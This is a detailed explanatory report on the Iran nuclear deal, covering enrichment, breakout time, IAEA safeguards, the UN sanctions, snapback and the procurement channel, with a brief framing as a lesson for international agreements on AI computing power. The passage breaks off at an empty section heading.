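# How the Iran nuclear deal turned imposed controls into agreed verification, and what its collapse means for agreements on AI computing power

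## Background: Iran's nuclear programme and the parties to the deal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), commonly known as the Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and unusually close inspection, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. Before the deal, the UN Security Council had placed procurement bans and inspection demands on Iran without its agreement. The deal replaced these imposed controls with agreed verification, meaning checks that the inspected state has accepted as part of a bargain. Both arrangements covered uranium, the machines that enrich it, and the goods a country has to buy to build those machines.

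### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium means raising that share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so operators link many of them in cascades, with each stage feeding the next. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operator enriches the uranium, and Iran has always maintained that it wants to make fuel.

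Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, which is within the power-reactor range. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent. By June 2025, Iran had built up a stockpile that included uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent.

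A plant enriching uranium to 90 percent has done most of the sorting by the time it reaches reactor grade, so these percentages are misleading if read as a straight scale. In natural uranium, roughly one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, a plant must remove about 113 of the other atoms, leaving one uranium-235 atom in a group of 27. Reaching 20 percent means removing about 22 more. Going from 20 to 60 percent takes another three or so, and from 60 to 90 percent only about half an atom. (This calculation ignores the uranium-235 that real plants lose in the waste stream.) The Congressional Research Service notes that material at 20 or 60 percent needs relatively little further effort to become weapons-grade.

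Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it holds, and how enriched that uranium is. The deal's negotiators set the limits so that, for a decade, Iran would need at least a year using its declared plants. In May 2025, long after Iran had stopped observing those limits, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated its breakout time at "probably less than one week".

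Breakout time covers only the uranium, and a bomb also needs a working design, a detonation system and machined metal parts. US intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that this other work would take Iran about a year too, though Iran could have done it while enriching the uranium. Breakout time also leaves out secret plants, which the US government considered the more likely route to a bomb. Negotiators found it useful because it combines the number of centrifuges, the kilograms of uranium and the enrichment level, all of which inspectors can check, into a single number to bargain over. News reports often confuse breakout time with estimates of the time to a finished weapon. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that US agencies put the time to a weapon at nine months before the June 2025 strikes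 and at a year afterwards.

### Dual-use goods and the suppliers' lists

Centrifuge rotors are thin tubes that must withstand very high speeds. The machines that shape these tubes from metal or wind them from fibre also make ordinary industrial parts. Such machines are called dual-use items because they have civilian uses but could also serve a weapons programme. A seller who accepts every order for them may equip an enrichment plant, but refusing every order would cut off harmless factories.

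The governments that export nuclear technology try to manage this through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members and keeps two lists. The group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* describes the items on the Part 1 list as "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use". They are nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the technology that goes with them. The Part 1 list is also called the Trigger List, because transferring an item on it triggers safeguards, the international inspection of nuclear material. The Part 2 list covers dual-use items, such as machine tools and lasers.

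Each member government, rather than the group, decides under its own law whether to license an export. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, a member that refuses a sale tells the others so that a rival supplier does not step in. The dual-use list is the harder of the two to apply, because a machine tool has many plausible uses and possible buyers, while a reactor has one plausible use and few possible buyers. The exporter of a machine tool has to find out who the buyer is and how the tool will be used after delivery. Under the deal, goods on either list could go to Iran only through a special approval procedure called the procurement channel. The British government's guidance for exporters, *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, still refers to it.

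### Safeguards agreement, Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, has worked in Iran under three sets of rules. The rules differ in how much inspectors can see and how easily Iran could drop them.

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, in 1970. It concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1974, and this agreement is the basis for inspections in the country. Iran declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check that Iran has not diverted any of the material. The agency may also verify that the declaration is complete, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) explains, inspectors working under this agreement alone can do little outside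 the places and activities the state has declared.

The Additional Protocol partly closes that gap. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) traces the protocol to the 1990s, after the IAEA had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons infrastructure. A state that applies it gives the agency more information about its whole nuclear industry. The state also gives inspectors access to places that support the programme without holding nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and inspectors at a declared site can ask to see more of it at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the protocol, but more than 140 states have adopted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and began applying it without ratifying it, then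 announced in February 2006 that it would stop.

Modified Code 3.1 is a narrower rule about when a state must give the IAEA the design of a new facility. It is part of the subsidiary arrangements, the document that sets out how a state carries out its safeguards agreement. The older version required the design no later than 180 days before the state brought nuclear material into the facility. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003 and told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one.

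The IAEA replied that neither side can change the arrangements alone. In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser called Iran's withholding of reactor designs "inconsistent with" its obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that this in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The dispute took on practical importance that September, when Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant already under construction at Fordow. Iran argued that the old rule had not yet required it to report the plant. Under the modified rule, it would have had to do so when it decided to build.

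So at the start of 2013 Iran was applying only its safeguards agreement, with the older notice rule. Because it had never ratified the Additional Protocol, it had been able to drop the most revealing layer of inspection without leaving any treaty.

### How the case reached the Security Council

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, said at a press conference that Iran had built nuclear sites without reporting them to the IAEA. Some of its information proved accurate. Two sites drew the most attention, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor whose spent fuel can yield plutonium, the other bomb material. US officials already knew about at least some of this work. The IAEA had had doubts about Iran but had never found it in violation. It opened an investigation that autumn, and its inspectors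 visited the sites in February 2003.

The first response was a bargain struck in October 2003. Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and cooperate with the investigation. In turn, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran nevertheless continued some enrichment-related work. A more detailed suspension agreement followed in November 2004 and lasted until August 2005, when Iran, under its new president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, resumed converting uranium into the compounds that enrichment requires. Meanwhile, inspectors had established that Iran had done a range of secret nuclear work, some of which violated its safeguards agreement.

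On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in noncompliance and urged it to give inspectors access to individuals, procurement records, dual-use equipment and certain military-owned workshops. The Congressional Research Service points out that Iran had no international legal obligation to do this. Yet the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later reported that without such measures the agency could make no progress in verifying that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. The access that inspectors needed beyond Iran's legal obligations would have to be compelled or negotiated.

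Before the deal, the UN Security Council tried to compel Iran to limit its nuclear programme. Iran announced in January 2006 that it would resume centrifuge research at Natanz, and in February the IAEA's board reported the case to the Council. The Council adopted six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, but Iran's enrichment programme kept growing. US intelligence agencies have long assessed that Iran also had a nuclear weapons programme and halted it in late 2003. Iran denies ever having worked on nuclear weapons.

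### Who made the deal, and what it limited

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* calls Iran's counterparts the "E3/EU+3": France, Germany and the United Kingdom; the European Union, through its foreign policy chief; and China, Russia and the United States. The usual American term is "P5+1", for the five permanent members of the Security Council plus Germany. All the parties, including Iran, had seats on a Joint Commission that handled disputes and approvals. The IAEA, which was not a party, carried out the inspections on its own legal authority and at the Security Council's request.

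*Annex I* of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the main limits. For ten years Iran could operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all at Natanz and all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Iran could also keep no nuclear material at Fordow during those 15 years. At Arak, it agreed to fill the openings of the old reactor's core vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a design that produces little plutonium.

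The deal allowed Iran too little enriched uranium for a single weapon. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contained about 203 kg of uranium, of which roughly 7.4 kg was uranium-235 at 3.67 percent enrichment. Even a sophisticated bomb takes about 9 kg of uranium, nearly all of it uranium-235, and a simple one takes about 15 kg. Iran would have had to start partly from natural uranium, and it was limited to a small number of slow centrifuges, so breakout would have taken a year. For comparison, the IAEA estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent.

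Iran also agreed to resume applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, to seek its ratification later, and to implement Modified Code 3.1 in full.

Advanced AI chips are also dual-use goods, since the same hardware can run a commercial service or a military programme, and governments already restrict their export without the buyers' consent. A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits or monitors the chips and data centres used for advanced AI. Anyone designing one can study Iran as an example of rival states turning imposed restrictions into checks that the restricted side accepted.

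### Timeline, 2002 to 2026

- August 2002: An exile group discloses undeclared nuclear sites in Iran.
- February 2003: IAEA inspectors visit the sites. Iran accepts Modified Code 3.1.
- October to December 2003: Iran agrees with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment, and signs the Additional Protocol.
- September 2005: The IAEA board finds Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement.
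- February 2006: The board reports Iran to the Security Council. Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol.
- July 2006 to June 2010: The Security Council adopts six resolutions on Iran.
- March 2007: Iran stops applying Modified Code 3.1.
- September 2009: Iran informs the IAEA of the Fordow enrichment plant.
- November 2013: Iran and the six powers conclude an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action.
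- July 2015: The parties conclude the deal on the 14th. On the 20th the Security Council endorses it in Resolution 2231.
- 16 January 2016: The deal takes effect and the earlier UN resolutions lapse.
- May 2018: The United States withdraws.
- July 2019: The IAEA verifies that Iran has begun to exceed the deal's limits.
- February 2021: Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol, Modified Code 3.1 and the monitoring specific to the deal.
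- June 2025: Israel and the United States bomb Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors.
- September 2025: The old UN sanctions return through snapback, the procedure in Resolution 2231 that restored them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.
- 18 October 2025: Iran declares the deal terminated.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel begin a second round of attacks, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes.
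- June 2026: The United States and Iran sign a memorandum of understanding that, according to Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, allows 60 days to negotiate a new nuclear deal.
- 13 November 2026: News breaks that Iran has declined talks on resuming inspections, citing the security situation, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026).
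- 19 November 2026: The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany press Iran at the IAEA board to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported.

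## Replacing imposed controls with agreed ones

The Security Council first demanded in July 2006, in Resolution 1696, that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from spent fuel). Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council began to add sanctions. By 2010 every UN member had to enforce a long list of bans, and Iran had no part in running them. In 2015 the parties to the deal went through these controls one at a time, turning some into procedures that Iran accepted and leaving others in place with an end date.

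### The controls the Council imposed

Four of the six resolutions contained the sanctions:

- Resolution 1737 (December 2006) barred all states from selling Iran goods for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also froze the assets of listed people and organisations.
- Resolution 1747 (March 2007) forbade Iran to export arms and added names to the list, among them Bank Sepah.
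- Resolution 1803 (March 2008) extended the sales ban to nearly all of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. Until then, a state had to block such an item only if it judged that the item would help the forbidden work. The resolution also barred some listed people from travelling.
- Resolution 1929 (June 2010) forbade Iran to work on ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, barred states from selling it heavy weapons, and tightened the restrictions on banks and shipping companies.

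The United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) includes the names that Resolution 1747 added to the sanctions list. One was Kavoshyar, a subsidiary of Iran's atomic energy organisation that had sought glass fibres, vacuum furnaces and laboratory equipment for the nuclear programme. Another was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a defence ministry scientist. Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview him.

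The 1737 Committee, made up of all 15 Security Council members, ran the sanctions. It collected states' reports on enforcement, ruled on exceptions and could add names to the sanctions list. In 2010 the Council asked the Secretary-General to create a Panel of Experts to monitor the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), and the panel investigated suspected violations. The committee asked Iran for comment several times, as its chair told the UN Security Council (2015), but Iran had no seat on the committee or the panel.

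The Council also made demands about inspection, but not all of them were binding. States have a legal duty to comply when the Council "decides" that they shall do something, but when it "calls upon" them, it is generally only urging. Resolution 1737 obliged Iran to give the IAEA the access it requested to verify the suspension and settle its outstanding questions, and Resolution 1929 obliged Iran to apply Modified Code 3.1. The Council only called upon Iran to comply with the Additional Protocol and ratify it, so the protocol stayed optional even when the pressure was at its height.

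Under Resolution 1747, the Council would suspend the sanctions if Iran halted all enrichment, including research, and would terminate them once Iran had met every demand. Support for this approach shrank. All 15 members voted for Resolution 1747. Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803, doubting that more sanctions would work, as the Arms Control Association reported. In 2010, Brazil and Turkey voted against Resolution 1929, and Lebanon abstained.

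### What replaced each control

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* has two main annexes. Annex A is the deal itself. Annex B is a statement by the seven parties other than Iran and contains the restrictions they wanted to keep.

| Imposed control | Replacement in 2015 | Who decides | Does Iran have a seat? | What Iran receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand to suspend all enrichment | Enrichment within agreed limits | The deal fixes the limits and the IAEA checks them; the Joint Commission handles questions, mostly by consensus | Yes, on the Joint Commission | A programme that the other parties accept |
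| Demand to suspend heavy-water work | A new design for the Arak reactor | The Joint Commission endorses the design | Yes | Foreign help in building it |
| Ban on nuclear and dual-use sales | The procurement channel, with approval sale by sale | The Joint Commission recommends; the Council can reject | On the Joint Commission, not on the Council | A legal way to buy |
| Orders on access and Modified Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1, the Additional Protocol, and a procedure for access disputes | The IAEA requests access; the Joint Commission settles disputes by consensus or by five votes of eight | Yes, with one vote and no veto | In time, the same treatment as other states without nuclear weapons |
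| Ban on missile work | A call to refrain, for up to eight years | The Council | No | Softer wording and an end date |
| Ban on sales of missile goods | Council approval case by case, for up to eight years | The Council | No | An end date |
| Bans on arms sales to and from Iran | Council approval case by case, for up to five years | The Council | No | An end date |
| Asset freezes and travel bans | The same measures for fewer names, for up to eight and five years | The Council | No | The removal of 36 names |
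| The 1737 Committee and the Panel of Experts | Oversight by the Council itself | The Council, with reports from the Joint Commission | Only on the Joint Commission | An end to the panel's investigations |

Iran got a seat on matters concerning its nuclear programme, but not on those concerning missiles, arms or sanctioned people. The largest change is in the top row. After nine years of demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, the Council endorsed a deal that let it keep thousands of centrifuges running. If the negotiators had offered Iran a seat but still demanded zero enrichment, Iran would very probably have kept refusing.

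The Panel of Experts disappeared, and no other body took over its job. Annex B left the Council to examine reports of violations and proposed that the Secretary-General report every six months. The Joint Commission would see the purchases that governments submitted to it, whereas the panel had also looked for purchases that buyers and sellers had hidden. But Spain's ambassador, who chaired the 1737 Committee, told members at the vote that his greatest happiness would be to see it disappear (UN Security Council, verbatim record of the *7488th meeting*, 2015).

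The missile restrictions stayed but were weakened. In 2010 the Council had decided that Iran "shall not" undertake activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In 2015 it called upon Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them. A missile can be capable of carrying a nuclear warhead without having been designed to, so the new wording let Iran argue that almost any test fell outside it. The ban on other states' sales of missile goods remained binding.

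The 36 names removed from the sanctions list included Kavoshyar and the manager of the Natanz enrichment plant, but Fakhrizadeh stayed on it. The Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran also came off. Under the new procurement rules, it could sign the certificates stating what an import was for, which it could hardly have done while under sanctions.

### The order of steps

The parties tried the exchange on a small scale before they wrote the full deal. Under the Joint Plan of Action of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, began diluting or converting its uranium enriched to 20 percent, and let inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow daily. In return it received limited sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in instalments. For two years Iran enriched uranium with the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, although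 the Council's resolutions requiring it to stop remained in force.

In July 2015 the US ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that Iran had kept its commitments throughout the negotiations. The European Union credited the interim agreement with providing the time and space for the talks. As a trial, the agreement showed that Iran would carry out measurable steps in return for modest payments, but it could not show what would happen once the main sanctions were gone, or when inspectors asked to see a place that Iran had not declared.

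The full deal then took effect in stages. Iran had until 15 October 2015 to finish answering the IAEA's questions about its past work. Adoption Day followed on 18 October, 90 days after the Council's vote, to give governments and legislatures time to review the text. The commitments came into force that day, but neither side had to carry out its main ones yet. The European Union and the United States prepared the legal acts to lift their own sanctions, effective on Implementation Day. Meanwhile, Iran removed centrifuges, reduced its uranium stockpile and disabled the core vessel at Arak.

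The old UN bans would have hindered this work, because Iran needed foreign partners to take its surplus uranium, modify Fordow and redesign Arak. The Council therefore exempted those three activities immediately, provided that the supplying state gave ten days' notice and secured a right to check where the goods ended up. The other bans stayed in place until the IAEA reported that Iran had completed its list. The agency did so on 16 January 2016, Implementation Day, and the UN, European and American measures changed at the same time. Iran had acted first, but the other side had already prepared the paperwork for those changes.

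From then on two clocks were running. The UN restrictions counted from Adoption Day, and the deal's nuclear limits generally counted from Implementation Day. On paper the schedule was:

- October 2020: The arms restrictions and the travel ban end.
- October 2023, called Transition Day: The missile restrictions and the asset freeze end. Iran seeks ratification of the Additional Protocol, and the US administration seeks legislation to end sanctions that it had so far only stopped applying.
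- October 2025, called Termination Day: Resolution 2231 ends, and the Council closes the Iranian file.
- January 2026: The cap on centrifuges ends.
- January 2031: The 15-year limits on enrichment level, the stockpile and Fordow end.
- January 2036: IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors ends.
- January 2041: IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends.

The 2020 and 2023 dates could have come sooner if the IAEA had reached its Broader Conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. Iran would still have had to keep to those limits until January 2031, but Resolution 2231 and its procedure for restoring sanctions would have expired in October 2025.

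### Accepting limits without accepting the old demands

Iran had never accepted that the Council had the authority to act on its programme. In 2007 its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, told the Council that its action was "unlawful, unnecessary and unjustifiable". He argued that the programme threatened nobody and so fell outside the Council's mandate. In a letter to the UN Secretary-General the following year, Iran (2008) called the sanctions "illegal measures".

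The legal argument behind this rested on the UN Charter, which provides for sanctions once the Security Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace. Security Council Report records a 2007 objection that the Council was treating Iran as such a threat without having made that determination. Resolution 1747 cites the Council's responsibility for international peace and Article 41 of the Charter, which covers non-military sanctions. It refers to "proliferation risks" but contains no finding of a threat.

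The negotiators of 2015 left this argument unresolved and worded the documents so that neither side had to give up its position. The deal's main provisions, which include the other parties' commitments as well as Iran's, appear under a heading that describes them as "voluntary measures". The enrichment limits appear as part of Iran's own long-term plan, which Iran undertakes to follow. In the resolution, the Council "endorses" the deal and "urges" its full implementation, but does not decide that Iran shall observe the nuclear limits. It terminates the earlier resolutions without commenting on whether they were lawful.

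Iran could therefore tell its public that it had obeyed no order. Its formal statement after the vote fits this position, basing its rejection of nuclear weapons on its own religious and strategic principles (Iran, 2015). The other powers could point out that the old resolutions had stayed in force until Iran acted. Another clause says that the deal sets no precedent for any other state. This protected the powers that negotiated with Iran from requests for the same enrichment terms, and it protected other countries from demands for the same inspections.

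Keeping Annex B separate had a similar effect for missiles and arms. Under a footnote in the deal, the resolution's provisions are not part of it, so Iran could test a missile and still maintain that it had never promised not to.

This wording made agreement possible, but it also let the parties interpret it differently. At the vote, Power described the missile restrictions as legally binding on "Iran and all States", and Lithuania's representative also spoke of binding obligations on Iran. However, the text on Iran's own missile work only calls upon Iran to refrain. Russia's ambassador told members that they had confirmed Iran's right to enrich uranium, and Iran's ambassador took the same view. The resolution recalls a right to "nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" but does not mention enrichment as part of that right.

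### How snapback worked

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could normally have stopped the Council from restoring sanctions after an Iranian breach. The drafters avoided this by having the Council vote, after a complaint, on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If any permanent member vetoed that resolution, the old sanctions would return by default, so a single member could restore them alone.

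Suppose that a party had complained to the Joint Commission on 1 March 2017 and had used every step. The calendar would have looked like this:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | A party complains. The Joint Commission has 15 days to resolve the issue. |
| 15 | 16 March | Foreign ministers have 15 days. A three-member Advisory Board can prepare a non-binding opinion in the same period. |
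| 30 | 31 March | The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the opinion. |
| 35 | 5 April | The complaining party notifies the Council of "significant non-performance". |
| 45 | 15 April | If no Council member has submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must submit one. |
| 65 | 5 May | The last day to adopt the draft. If it fails, the sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. |

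No one could stall by prolonging the early stages, because extending them took consensus and the complaining party could refuse. Council members could not avoid the vote by declining to propose a draft, because the president then had to propose one. The complaining party only had to believe there was significant non-performance, and did not have to prove a breach to a neutral judge. During the 30 days, that party could stop the countdown by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. The Council could also "decide otherwise", but a veto could block that as well.

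The two documents do not fully match. Under the deal, a complaining party is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute process before going to the Council. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to use that process, and the 30 days start when the notification arrives. The resolution also names the United States as a participant but has no rule for a participant that leaves, and Council members argued over this gap in 2020.

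The procedure was almost useless to Iran. Iran could complain like any other party, but taking a complaint through the full timetable would only have restored the sanctions on Iran. Its real remedy was to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and it announced in advance that it would do so if sanctions came back. Iran could therefore respond to a grievance by degrees, for instance by exceeding one limit slightly, while the default on the other side was the return of six resolutions together.

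Snapback would also have ended parts of the new arrangement. The procurement channel would have lost its basis in the resolution, and the ten-year end date would have lapsed, leaving the restored sanctions with no expiry. The sanctions would not have applied retroactively to contracts already signed if the work was consistent with the deal and with both the old and the new resolutions. But the old resolutions contained the bans, so requiring consistency with them removed much of this protection.

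The parties thus had good reason not to use snapback over small breaches. Germany's representative called it an "additional incentive" for Iran to comply. It could deter a large violation, but the threat was less believable against a series of minor ones, because a party that carried it out would probably have lost the inspections too.

### Whether an agreement under sanctions counts as consent

The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, but the speakers then disagreed about what had led to the deal. Power credited the UN sanctions with "a critical role" in laying the groundwork for talks. The French ambassador, François Delattre, argued that without pressure "calls for dialogue would have been in vain". Iran's ambassador, Gholamali Khoshroo, called the deal a victory for diplomacy over pressure and coercion, which he said had "produced no results over the past 37 years".

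Each side's account fits poorly with its own interests. Iran would need Power and Delattre to be right about the sanctions if it ever wanted to escape the deal by claiming it had been forced to agree, while Khoshroo's version better served Western governments if they wanted the deal to stand as Iran's free choice. Each government was presumably speaking to its own public, so the speeches are weak evidence of why Iran agreed.

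Iran arguably did not consent freely, because refusing the deal would have left it under UN, European and American sanctions on its banks, oil sales, shipping and insurance, and under the threat of American or Israeli attack. To get relief, it had to accept limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of any state. If it left later, any permanent member of the Security Council could bring the UN sanctions back. On this view, the deal was another imposed control, except that Iran now helped administer it.

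One can argue that Iran's consent was valid despite the pressure, because Iran had refused so much. It rejected the six powers' offer of 2006, endured four rounds of sanctions and kept enriching until the other side gave up its central demand. According to Power, by July 2015 Iran had enough enriched uranium for about ten weapons if it enriched the material further, and a breakout time of two to three months. That gave it something to bargain with. Power also recalled that "any party could have walked away" at many points in two years of talks, and Khoshroo told the Council that "we only accept commitments that we can abide by". If pressure always invalidated consent, no sanctions dispute could end in a valid agreement.

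International law gives more support to the second view. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning the use of such pressure to obtain treaties. In any case, the United States regarded the deal as a political commitment, not a treaty.

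The negotiators left open whether the Security Council's sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 were lawful. If they were, Iran already had a duty to comply, and the powers made a concession by offering to lift the sanctions in exchange for less than full compliance. If they were not, the powers were making Iran bargain for trade it was already entitled to. People who have decided whether the resolutions were lawful have usually also decided whether Iran truly consented to the deal.

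Iran's long refusal seems the best evidence available that it chose to agree and had some power over the terms, because those terms moved a long way towards Iran before it accepted them. The refusal does not show that sanctions brought Iran to agree. By 2013 the sanctions had tightened, the six powers had become willing to accept some enrichment, and Iran had elected a new president, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects. The argument that Iran consented also applies only to the deal itself. Annex B was the other parties' statement, and its restrictions on arms and missiles remained imposed controls until they expired in 2020 and 2023.

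## How a sale passed through the procurement channel

The rules for the procurement channel were in both annexes of Resolution 2231. Annex B, a statement by the powers that negotiated with Iran, required every state to get the Security Council's approval before selling Iran nuclear or dual-use goods. The other annex was the deal itself, and its own *Annex IV*, which the EEAS published, set out how decisions were made. Iran had a vote in those decisions because it sat with the six powers on the Procurement Working Group, the part of the Joint Commission that reviewed each sale.

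In *Preliminary Assessment of the JCPOA Procurement Channel*, Albright and Stricker (2015), two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, expected the channel to help expose unapproved purchases. They also thought it could keep Iran from stockpiling equipment for a rapid expansion if the deal ended. Exposing unapproved purchases depended on giving honest buyers a lawful route. Under the old bans, an Iranian car maker had much the same reason to smuggle a machine tool as a secret centrifuge workshop did. Once the car maker could apply openly, a listed machine found in Iran without an approval letter was suspicious in itself.

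### What needed approval

The channel covered:

- all goods and technology on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, apart from the exemptions described below
- unlisted goods, if the exporting state judged that they could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work that the deal did not allow
- services connected with these goods, such as training, technical help, finance and brokering
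- Iranian investment in uranium mining and certain nuclear businesses abroad

The rule on unlisted goods depended on the exporting state's attention. In *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016, updated 2017), Albright and Stricker feared that officials in countries with weak export controls would not recognise even the listed goods. They wanted the United States and its allies to send every government a list of the unlisted goods that buyers commonly sought.

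The annexes treated military buyers differently. Annex B covered listed goods whoever the buyer was, but Annex IV let the working group review dual-use goods only if they were for Iran's nuclear programme or for civilian use. The application form had a box for each of those uses but none for military use. According to Albright and Stricker, Iran argued at a rehearsal in December 2015, with Russian support, that the group had no authority over military purchases. Albright and Stricker expected this argument to gain Iran nothing, because the case would then go to the Security Council, where the United States could block it. They worried more that a missile factory would pose as a civilian buyer.

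The exporting state had to apply for approval. Iran insisted on this during the negotiations, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, and Iran's UN ambassador cited the rule in 2018 after reports that shipments had bypassed the channel. The Washington Institute called the ambassador's letter "brazen" because Iran could have refused such goods. Annex IV supports this criticism, since it barred all parties to the deal, including Iran, from taking part in these transfers before they were approved.

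### What the exporting state had to send

A coordinate measuring machine measures a manufactured part very precisely by running a probe over it. Car makers use these machines to check engine parts, and a centrifuge workshop could use one to check rotors. Albright and Stricker reported that one such machine was among the first 16 proposals, and Iran's car industry was the most frequent buyer.

Suppose that a German firm wanted to sell one to an Iranian car maker. The firm had to apply to the German authorities, because the Security Council took no applications from companies and did not answer their enquiries. If the authorities supported the sale, Germany submitted a proposal to the Council, normally by email. It had to contain:

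- a description of the machine
- contact details for the exporter and the Iranian importer
- the intended use and the place of use, with a certificate from an Iranian authority
- the export licence number, the contract date and the transport details, which could follow later but had to arrive before the machine was shipped

The Joint Commission (2016) published optional forms with notes on how to complete them. A description such as "tools" was too general, and a product name alone was not enough. The place of use meant the factory where the machine would be used, even if the buyer's head office had ordered it. If the importer was only a middleman, Germany also had to name the final user. An incomplete proposal would probably fail.

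The form had no question about whether another supplier had already refused the same buyer. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other about such refusals, and Albright and Stricker wanted every proposal to list them. They reported that Russia had proposed deleting the existing records of refused sales to Iran.

Approval came as a letter with a reference number, which the exporter could show to customs. The approval could also cover shipping, insurance and payment for the same sale, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017). If the exporter then wanted to send two machines instead of one, Germany might have to apply again.

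### The timetable

UN staff translated the papers if necessary and passed them to the Coordinator, an EU representative who ran the working group. The Coordinator had one working day to circulate them, and the review period began only after that. The table shows the longest possible route for the sale of the German machine, counting Monday to Friday as working days and ignoring public holidays.

| Working day | Date in 2017 | Step |
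|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 September | The Coordinator circulates the proposal. |
| 20 | 9 October | The first review period ends. One member has asked for more time, and nobody has refused. |
| 30 | 23 October | The extended review ends. One member has refused. |
| 35 | 30 October | The last day for two members to refer the case to the Joint Commission. They do so. |
| 45 | 13 November | The Joint Commission's time runs out. It has agreed by consensus to recommend the sale. |
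| 50 | 20 November | The Council's time to reject the recommendation runs out, and the sale has its approval. |

The refusal in this example had to arrive after day 20. Under the Joint Commission's practical arrangements of January 2016, an earlier refusal ruled out an extension, even if another member had asked for one, and sent the case straight to the five-day period for referral.

Fifty working days is ten weeks, and translation and handovers between offices took extra time. Most cases were probably quicker. The UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017), a briefing for member states, gives the time from submission to notice of the decision as 46 calendar days, presumably on average, or about 33 working days. A 20-day review and the Council's five days account for 25 of those, so extensions and paperwork seem to have added about eight.

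### What happened if members stayed silent

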